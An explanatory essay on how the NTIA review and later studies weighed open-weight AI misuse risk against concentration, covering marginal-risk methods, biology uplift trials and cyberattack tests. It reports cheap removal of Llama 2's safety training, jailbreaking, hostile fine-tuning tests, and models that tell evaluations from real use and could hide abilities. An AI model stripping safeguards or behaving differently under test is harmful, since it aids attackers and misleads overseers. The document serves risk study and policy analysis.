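# How Governments Have Weighed the Misuse of Open-Weight AI Against Market and Power Concentration

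## What open-weight models are and why governments were asked to assess them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. ChatGPT and many other well-known products run on closed models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and people can use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and others have published the weights of some of their models, though not always of their most advanced ones.

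Governments took an interest because such releases let universities, small companies and hobbyists use and change AI that only a handful of firms can afford to build, but give people who want to do harm the same access. The developer cannot take the model back from them. The main American study of this trade-off is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy.

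### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power and produces the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can skip the training, as NTIA (2024) explained in the press release that opened its review. In its report, the agency named three consequences of releasing them.

Users can customize an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Without new data, they can also merge it with other models, or shrink it by storing the weights as less precise numbers or deleting some of them. Customizing a model costs far less and takes less skill than training one from scratch, but it also lets people remove safeguards. NTIA cited researchers who put the cost of removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama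 2, with its performance intact, at less than $200. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, through clever prompts ("jailbreaking") or the fine-tuning services that some developers offer, but the developer can still screen what users send.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw access, moderate use or see what people do with the model. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Platforms still have some influence. GitHub, the code-hosting company, pointed out in its comment to NTIA that most things posted online stay obscure unless a platform helps people find them.

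Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines or on rented servers. A hospital or a bank can therefore use it on confidential records without sending them to the developer. For the same reason, the developer cannot spot a user who is trying to write malware. But NTIA noted that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, where a legal takedown request is more likely to work than against a small model on a laptop.

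Releasing a model's weights is, for practical purposes, permanent. Weights are a file, and once an unknown number of people hold copies, nobody can find and erase them all. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, wrote during the government's review, "Once opened, a model cannot later be closed or effectively contained." A restriction therefore works best on models that nobody has released yet. If a government acts too late, it cannot recall the model, whereas it can lift a restriction it imposed too early, although the research and businesses lost in the meantime may not come back.

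### Openness as a matter of degree

Besides deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer can publish or withhold the training data, code and documentation. It can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or widen access in stages while watching for problems. It can attach a license that forbids certain uses, though such terms are hard to enforce. It can publish a base model and build a closed commercial product on top of it.

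This is why "open source" is usually the wrong name for open-weight models. The term has ten fixed criteria for ordinary software, and CSET cited Meta's Llama 2 models as an example of open weights released under a license that does not meet all of them. *AI openness*, a 2025 primer for policymakers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), likewise treats "open source" as a software term that does not fully fit AI.

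Stripping a model's safeguards requires only its weights and a modest amount of computing power, while a competitor building the next model also needs training data, expertise and a great deal more computing power. Releasing the weights alone may therefore create most of the danger but only part of the hoped-for competition.

### The two concerns

The first concern is that people may deliberately misuse a model, for instance to develop a weapon, break into computer systems or make fake sexual images of real people. Publishing weights could make this easier because it lets users remove safeguards and work unobserved.

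The second is concentration. Very few companies can afford to train the largest models. If all of them keep their weights private, everyone else has to use AI on those companies' terms, and a company can cut off a start-up that threatens its business. Published weights give the start-up an alternative.

Both camps include companies with commercial interests. In *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, an Associated Press report on NTIA's findings, O'Brien (2024) described OpenAI as advocating closed models to limit misuse and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as lobbying for openness to promote innovation. JD Vance, then a senator and Donald Trump's running mate, had warned that the heads of big technology companies were pushing for regulation that could entrench their own position. The camps have since shifted. The OECD noted that OpenAI released a family of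 open-weight models, GPT-OSS, in August 2025.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Concentration of power is broader, and means that a few firms, officials or states control AI and can use it to exert power over others. Market concentration can lead to concentration of power, but power could also be concentrated in a country with a dozen competing AI suppliers if the government made them all serve its own ends. CSET described people who worry about this broader problem, in which control over AI development could give a few organizations excessive political or economic influence.

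Official reviews have mostly examined market concentration. NTIA used the phrase "concentration of power", but in a passage about start-ups competing in markets for products built on large models. Reviews probably focus on markets partly because officials can count firms and estimate the cost of entering a market, but have no comparable measure of who could use AI to gain power over others.

### The executive order and the review

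The American review began with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. In section 4.6, Biden wrote that widely available weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". He gave the secretary of commerce 270 days to consult the public and send him a report with policy recommendations. The assistant secretary who runs the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was to do this work in consultation with the secretary of state.

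Section 4.6 listed three topics for the consultation:

- the risks when people fine-tune these models or remove their safeguards
- the benefits to AI innovation and research, including research into safety
- the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that could manage both

The list did not include competition, which Biden dealt with elsewhere in the order through a general commitment to address dominant firms' use of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against their competitors. The formal mandate therefore specified misuse fairly precisely but covered concentration only under the broad heading of benefits and "other implications".

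The mandate covered only what the order called dual-use foundation models. To count as one, a model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in the data without human labels). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, which for present purposes means weights, and be useful across a wide range of contexts. Last, it must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The White House gave three examples of such dangers:

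- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. That clause is important for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

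NTIA launched its request for comment on February 21, 2024. The notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024) five days later, with comments due by March 27. NTIA wrote in the background section that concentrating access in a few organizations could hold back innovation, and that open-weight models might lessen the problem. It also mentioned that such models could help people resist authoritarian regimes, which concerns power more broadly, but its questions on competition were all about markets and industries.

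NTIA asked nine numbered questions, most with several parts. It asked how widely weights must circulate before they count as "widely available", offering 10,000 or a million recipients as possible cutoffs, and how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. It asked how the risks compare with those of closed models and of other software, how open weights affect competition, and whether anyone can regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost and how reliably. It also asked how policymakers should balance the "potentially competing interests of innovation, competition, and security".

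NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events, and it based its findings in large part on this feedback. The commenters included universities and civil liberties groups, but also Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Databricks and Hugging Face, which all had a financial stake in the outcome.

In its report, published on July 30, 2024, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to leave the weights unrestricted for now, monitor the risks and be ready to act.

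The agency found insufficient evidence in both directions, which is weaker than an endorsement, but it presented the conclusion more warmly than that. In that day's press release, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness". Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, told O'Brien that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk" and that the report reflected "a more balanced view".

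### The limits of a size threshold

The order's phrase "at least tens of billions of parameters" is imprecise, and NTIA read it as a threshold of about 10 billion. Size then mostly determined which models counted, although the definition also requires dangerous capabilities. NTIA acknowledged that not every foundation model has these capabilities, but it still used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" interchangeably.

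Many harmful uses involve models below the threshold. People were already using open-weight image generators to make child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent. One of those generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the threshold. No open-weight text-to-image model exceeded 10 billion parameters when NTIA wrote. Most of the open-weight models that could produce political deepfakes were also below the threshold, as were some biological design tools, which help scientists work with proteins or DNA and may have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

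Parameter counts also become less reliable over time as a measure of ability. NTIA compared two of Meta's language models to show this. Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters, is large enough to meet the definition. Llama 3 8B, which did not exist when Biden signed the order, is too small at 8 billion, yet NTIA reported that it outperforms the larger model on a number of benchmarks, or standard tests. NTIA's source was an April 2024 post on Dev.to, a blogging site for programmers, which is thin support in a report to the president. But the broader argument does not depend on this comparison. As training methods improve, smaller models can match what once took a larger one, so a fixed parameter count misses more of the capable models.

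NTIA called the threshold a limitation of its report and gave it as one reason for recommending continued monitoring. It discussed abusive images and deepfakes by extrapolating from the small models to larger ones, although the misuse already happening came largely from the small models, which were outside the report's scope. The agency also used this fact to argue against restriction, since a rule limited to models above 10 billion parameters would not cover the image generators that people were abusing. That is a sound objection to a rule based on size, but a weak argument for leaving the smaller models unrestricted, a question outside the order's scope.

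An assessment confined to large open-weight models probably also misses part of how openness benefits start-ups and researchers, because small models are the cheapest to run and adapt.

NTIA advised the government to consider factors besides parameter count, such as a model's training data, tested capabilities and number of users. It did not propose a new parameter threshold. It noted that the trend could justify either a broader threshold, to catch small models that have become capable, or a narrower one, to keep the rules from spreading to ever more developers as training gets cheaper.

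## Deciding which risks and benefits count

The executive order specified which models NTIA should study, but not which effects to attribute to publishing their weights. A criminal can write a phishing email with an open-weight model, a closed model or no AI at all, so some of the harm would occur even if nobody published weights again. The agency therefore counted only marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that published weights add to what closed models and other technology already bring. It also excluded risks and benefits that policy could not plausibly affect.

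The comparison guards against a rule that restricts open-weight models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It also leaves out a great deal, and later critics have asked whether it leaves out too much.

### The three conditions

To count as marginal in NTIA's review, a risk or benefit had to meet all of these conditions:

1. It differs in size between open-weight and closed dual-use foundation models.
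2. It is greater than with other technology. That means search engines and other non-AI products, but also AI models that fall outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from models whose weights developers will publish in the future, over and above the weights that are already public.

Restricting weights can only stop future releases, so the agency asked how much the next model would add to those already in circulation. It considered this comparison most relevant to such restrictions. Other policies, such as tighter controls on the sale of laboratory materials, can also reduce harm from existing models.

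NTIA arranged its findings by subject, but sorting some of them by condition shows what each condition does. Suppose someone with no scientific training wants a model's help to make a biological weapon. The comparison with closed models excludes any help this person could also get by jailbreaking a closed model. It leaves the extra danger that comes from being able to strip out an open model's safeguards easily, fine-tune it on specialist data and pass the altered version to others unobserved. NTIA could not say how large that extra danger is.

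The comparison with other technology then excludes whatever the person could find with a search engine. In 2024 this excluded nearly everything, because NTIA concluded that no current model, open or closed, helped with such tasks more than information on the internet did. An endnote offered AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, as a counterpoint. Last, the condition about future releases excludes any help that existing open-weight models give. This leaves only the additional help from a model that does not exist yet, perhaps one with better multi-step reasoning or trained on confidential data.

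Suppose a start-up wants to sell a tool for legal analysis. It could build the tool on a closed model, so market entry itself is not a marginal benefit of open weights. Open weights would still let it adapt the model more deeply, keep clients' files on its own machines and avoid paying a developer for access, and no developer could cut it off for becoming a rival. But small open-weight models also offer these advantages, so only the part that requires a large model counts. Since large models such as Llama 2 70B are already public, the marginal benefit is only what the start-up would gain from an open-weight model better than those it can already download. That gain may be large if closed competitors have pulled ahead, and very small if the free models are good enough for legal work.

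NTIA did not apply its own conditions this strictly. It counted benefits that existing open-weight models already provide. Among the risks, it discussed a case in which criminals may have used Llama 2 to steal employees' login details, although no restriction could take Llama 2 away from them.

### Where the method came from

Five months before the agency reported, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that disputes about misuse be settled by looking at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools. They wanted to explain why researchers who studied the same models came to opposite conclusions. Open-weight language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. A researcher who checks only the model will therefore find a danger that one who also checks a search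 engine will not.

They adapted a method from computer security, threat modeling, into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including how an attacker would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Gather evidence of the risk that open-weight models add, given that background.
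5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They considered those six insufficient on their own to show that open weights had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong.

They also applied the method to two cases themselves, and the results differed enough to show that it does not automatically favor openness. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but fine-tuned open-weight models let non-experts make them of specific individuals,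 and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

NTIA kept the comparisons with closed models and older technology, extended them to benefits, and added the condition about future releases. But its conditions do not mention defenses, so a risk could count as marginal even if someone could easily block it. Neither method is enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that theirs cannot weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

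Those who commented on the government's review generally supported the approach. They included Meta, Microsoft, GitHub and Databricks, which all had commercial reasons to favor open release. GitHub added that the available evidence did not justify restrictions, and Databricks said developers should be free to publish even the most advanced weights. Staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face had also co-written the academic paper. Support also came from civil liberties groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats. Still, the method suits companies that publish weights, because people who want a restriction have little evidence to cite as long as nobody has measured the added risk.

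### How the baseline can decide the answer

Whether AI-generated sexual images count as an added risk depends on what open-weight models are compared with. Kapoor and colleagues compared open-weight image generators with Photoshop and found a serious added risk. NTIA's conditions also require a comparison with small AI models, and the image generators that people were abusing were small. On a strict reading, those conditions would exclude the risk, because a large open-weight image generator would add little to the abuse that small ones already make possible, but NTIA discussed the risk anyway.

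OpenAI's gpt-oss release raises the same difficulty for biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested the larger model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that dangerous biology requires. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Compared with those rivals, the release added almost no risk. The added risk could look large compared with a world without such models, though, because the best models on the test came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

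NTIA gave no formula, but requiring all three conditions at once amounts roughly to this:

*marginal risk = risk from the new open-weight model − the highest risk among closed models, other technology and existing open-weight models*

An open-weight model is therefore judged against the most dangerous alternative, so a reckless closed developer can make an equally reckless open release look harmless. The agency warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open-weight model, and that governments should manage the risks of both. But none of its conditions sets a level of risk that is too high regardless of the alternatives. An open model may also end up more dangerous than a closed one that was equally dangerous at release, because only the closed model's developer can repair or withdraw it.

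A developer's marginal risk can look small even when that developer is likely to cause a disaster. In an example from the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Together they make a disaster 99.2 percent likely. If one of them stops, the chance falls only to 96 percent, so each can truthfully say that it adds about three percentage points. *marginal risk is bs* objects that the concept of marginal risk has become an institution that justifies unacceptable risk-taking.

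Companies have begun to reason in this way about one another. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six AI companies refer in their safety policies, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft includes open-weight models in its comparison, and Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A careless open release could therefore lead companies to loosen the safeguards on closed models, which would make the next open release look safer by comparison. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also point out that the comparison can miss the harm someone could do by combining two models to do what neither could do alone.

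The same researchers still consider marginal risk sensible in general. Catastrophes are rare and their probability is hard to estimate, but it is often possible to tell whether one system is more dangerous than another. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favors marginal risk for dangers that predate AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as analysts express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

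I would be wrong to expect one number to answer every policy question here.

Comparing a model with its alternatives helps to show whether restricting it would reduce harm, but cannot show whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

Two proposals would at least make the comparison explicit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers disclose whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets the baseline as a world where attackers do not use language models. It estimates the risk in that world from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment, and calculates how much risk the models add.

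### Small additions that accumulate

Under the condition about future releases, the baseline rises every time a developer publishes a more dangerous model. If each release raised the chance of an attack by 10 percent over the previous level, ten releases would multiply that chance by about 2.6, although each comparison would show only a 10 percent increase.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make this objection in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They warn that risk can grow substantially over successive releases even if each increase looks acceptable. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compared this to a frog in slowly heating water and called for companies or regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations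 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects any policy that makes an open-weight release depend on comparison with the developer's previous one.

NTIA could reply that old weights stay public whatever the government does, so blocking one more model prevents only the harm that model would add. That is correct for a single decision, but a government usually makes a rule for a whole series of releases, and the rule could prevent the entire increase in risk. In the example above, officials should credit the rule with avoiding a 2.6-fold rise rather than a 10 percent one. They would also have to add up the lost benefits over the same series, because the condition about future releases makes those look small too. Risk need not keep rising with capability, because defenses may improve in the meantime.

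A fixed limit would solve the problem only if somebody set it and others accepted it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that in most mature safety-critical industries, organizations judge the risk that remains after safety measures against criteria they set in advance. AI developers have no shared baseline or limit.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Even with an agreed baseline, someone has to measure the next model against it. NTIA noted that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. Their results describe the baseline but offer little basis for predictions about future models. The agency warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release, which is too late for a restriction on an open-weight model to work. The conditions thus focus on unreleased models, which officials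 know least about.

The agency responded by looking for leading indicators, especially the abilities of the best closed models, since it expected open-weight models to gain similar abilities within months or years. Developers can also produce evidence before they publish. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harm and reported that even these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Such tests weaken the claim that evidence must come after release, but they depend on the developer's willingness to run them. They have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues observe that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

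The most detailed attempt to combine these repairs is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. It keeps the comparison with existing tools and closed models. It also asks developers to attack their own model before release, by fine-tuning it and altering its weights, to find the worst that a well-resourced user could do with it. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any material change, such as to the training data or the model's ability to use tools. Because nobody can control an open-weight model after release, the framework treats it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

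They also recommend releasing some models in stages, so that outsiders have time to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way, first to vetted security partners for testing, then to other users through an API, and finally as published weights.

To deal with accumulation, Tse and colleagues want developers to suspend any release that crosses fixed "red lines" and to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. But they also base scrutiny on how far a model trails the best closed models, with only light measures for those well behind. This brings back the moving baseline, because as closed models improve, an open-weight model of a given ability falls further behind and qualifies for lighter checks, even though it is no less dangerous.

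## The evidence on misuse

NTIA needed evidence of what people could do with AI models in mid-2024 to apply its three conditions, and that evidence was much better for some risks than for others. The agency had one substantial experiment on biological weapons, and expert judgment and a few reports on cyberattacks. For abusive images, investigators had already documented harm. This was the only risk for which the agency concluded outright that open-weight models had increased the danger beyond that posed by both closed models and older technology. Later experiments have made some of the 2024 findings out of date, most clearly the one on cyberattacks.

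### Biological weapons: the RAND experiment

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attackers, run by RAND, an American research organization. RAND gave each three-person team one of four scenarios. In one, a doomsday cult wanted to cause a global catastrophe. In another, a private military company wanted to prepare for a client's conventional military campaign.

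Twelve teams made up the core of the experiment. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot that the researchers called LLM A, and a third had a different one, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan, and they did no laboratory work.

Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four judged the operation, and Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into one:

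*viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)*

This formula penalizes lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 on both counts gets 3.0, while a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets only 2.2. The twelve core teams scored as follows:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
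| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. No plan was close to good enough to carry out.

The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point, and that confirming a difference of 0.22 would require a sample ten times larger. Their figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, and an improvement of 0.8 on an average of 3.5 would be large enough to matter.

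A team's membership seems to have mattered more than its access to a chatbot. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or AI had a chatbot but scored only 2.12 and 1.25. An extra team of people skilled at jailbreaking scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen. However, only four experts marked its plan, and the plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs showed that this team owed its score to careful reading of the academic literature rather than to the chatbot.

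For a report on open-weight models, the most serious limitation is that Mouton and colleagues tested no fine-tuned models and none without guardrails. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. To some extent, then, the experiment measured how well two companies' guardrails worked in the summer of 2023. Users of an open-weight model can remove its guardrails. Doing so cost less than $200 in the Llama 2 case that NTIA cited.

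The results for LLM B partly answer this objection. LLM B gave information far more readily, and one team said they could "easily get around its safeguards", but the teams using it still did worse than the teams with only the internet. They lost time checking its answers and having to extract them in small pieces. A chatbot that answered readily was therefore not much use in 2023, at least to people who could already read the literature.

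Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, likewise urged readers to treat this study and another recent one as guides for future research, not as definitive.

### The claim that no model offered uplift

NTIA was less careful when it stated flatly that no current model offered uplift over the internet. Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a model gives someone beyond the tools they already have. NTIA's claim also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the RAND team did not study.

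The claim's endnote cites no evidence for it and contains only the AlphaFold counterpoint, which if anything suggests the opposite. NTIA cited the RAND study in four other endnotes, one of them for the statement that the comparison with closed models and search engines "remains unclear". NTIA therefore called the comparison unclear and stated its result on the same page. The RAND study would have supported the narrower claim that one small experiment had found no measurable help with planning a biological attack.

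The agency had better grounds for doubting that information is the main obstacle. An attacker also needs laboratory equipment and practical skill to produce the agent, and has to obtain legally controlled materials. The historical record fits this view. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among the roughly 210,000 terrorist attacks of the past 50 years, with a median death toll of zero.

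Biological design tools worried NTIA for another reason. They can produce new information, whereas a chatbot mostly repeats existing information. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA about Evo, an open-weight model of DNA with 7 billion parameters. Less than a month after its release, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. The center argued that a developer can leave a dangerous ability out of a model, but cannot prevent others from adding it once the weights are public. Evo is below the 10-billion-parameter threshold, but NTIA said that capable design tools of any size belonged in the discussion.

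### Biology experiments since 2024

Two studies from February 2026 show how far the 2024 claim has aged. They seem at first to contradict each other.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with biology problems they can solve at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written questions for two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did programming tasks, usually one each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with an expert comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

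In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks modeled on the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

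Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, but both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

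The trial is more relevant to open weights than RAND's because the researchers used models without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Like RAND's, its result is imprecise. Only nine people finished in total, so the main comparison is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to AI raising it more than two and a half times.

Together, the two studies suggest that by 2025 AI was helping novices a great deal with knowledge and perhaps a little with laboratory work. NTIA's claim is therefore out of date about knowledge. It is still unclear whether it is also out of date about building a weapon, and the models in both studies are now more than a year old.

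The gap between knowledge and practice may narrow. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so part of the bottleneck was that novices didn't use the models well. Lee, Worland and colleagues found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) that AI agents can already carry out the first steps of operating biological software, which could lower the expertise a user needs. An agent that runs a design tool for its user combines the dangers of chatbots and design tools, which NTIA had treated as separate.

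This evidence does not isolate the risk added by publishing a model's weights. The models named in both studies were closed, and almost 90 percent of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If closed models' safeguards are that easy to get around, an open-weight model of equal ability adds less risk than it seems to, although the developer of a closed model can tighten its filters later.

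### How developers have tested open-weight models for biology

Much of the recent evidence on open-weight models comes from the companies that build them. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of its coming models to reach its high-risk class for biological weapons. Two months later the company released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the hostile fine-tuning test described earlier, which covered biology and hacking. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's high-risk level. But the paper also reports that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability compared with other open-weight models.

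This is a much better test than asking an unmodified chatbot for help, since it imitates what an attacker with the weights could do. But its results will become outdated, because the comparison was with the closed and open-weight models of August 2025.

Other developers have reached similarly reassuring conclusions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applied Meta's safety framework to an open-weight model and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe. The framework covers whether people with low or moderate skill could get medium-impact weapons and whether highly skilled people could get high-impact biological ones. The tests concentrated on biology, so they provide less evidence about chemical weapons than the label "chemical and biological" suggests.

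*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates Beam's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, and reports that outside evaluations, where applicable, supported these ratings. For biological weapons, it compares Beam with twelve open models, including gpt-oss and GLM-5.3. Like any marginal comparison, this would not reveal a problem that all thirteen models share.

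Outside testing can lead a developer to fix a model's safeguards before release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risk, describes a closed OpenAI model that remained highly capable in biology, without a distinct jump over earlier models. With the separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all such requests. The filters had blocked these requests throughout. A developer that publishes weights can make the same repair before release, but cannot rely on such filters afterward.

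The methods remain unsettled. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* divides them into automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and human uplift trials like the ones above. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they leave out the back-and-forth of a person working on a problem with a model, and the field as a whole is "methodologically immature". Officials have grown more concerned anyway. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern, though none has happened yet.

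### Cyberattacks in the 2024 report

According to NTIA, attackers could use open-weight models to write phishing emails, clone voices, produce malware, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or attack other AI models. The agency offered little evidence that any of this was happening. Its main example was the Llama 2 case. It wrote in the text that the model "may have helped" criminals obtain employees' login details, but in an endnote that it "has already helped" them. Both statements cite the same news article about findings by CrowdStrike, a security company.

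The most authoritative judgment came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which concluded in January 2024, as quoted by NTIA, that finding and exploiting software flaws would still depend on human expertise in the near term. Any limited uplift would therefore "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable. The center also saw a "realistic possibility" that shortages of expertise, equipment, time and money would matter less as more sophisticated models spread. Drawing on the same assessment, NTIA suggested that open weights might at first make the most difference in phishing and other forms of deception.

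This was a forecast about AI in general, and it did not make the comparison between open-weight and closed models that NTIA's method required. Some of the agency's other evidence concerned closed models, such as research in which they hacked websites without human help.

NTIA concluded that the marginal risk was "unclear" and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. Like Kapoor and colleagues, it pointed to existing hacking tools and the models' defensive value. It also noted that criminals whose methods worked might not bother to learn new ones. But a large increase in attacks could overwhelm the police even if none of the attacks was new.

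### Cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on misuse has changed the most. It was still reassuring in August 2025, when Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking competitions and found that the model remained weaker than o3.

By September 2026, an open-weight model was close in cyberattack ability to a closed model that its developer had considered too dangerous to release. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarizes an analysis that Anthropic published on September 29 about GLM-5.3, the Z.AI model whose staged release the previous section described. In one test, models had to build a working attack on a known flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided about five months earlier not to release publicly, succeeded in 56. With so few successes, the difference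 between 12 and 14 percent could easily be chance.

In a second test, on open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6. Those rates are low, but GLM-5.3's predecessor and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

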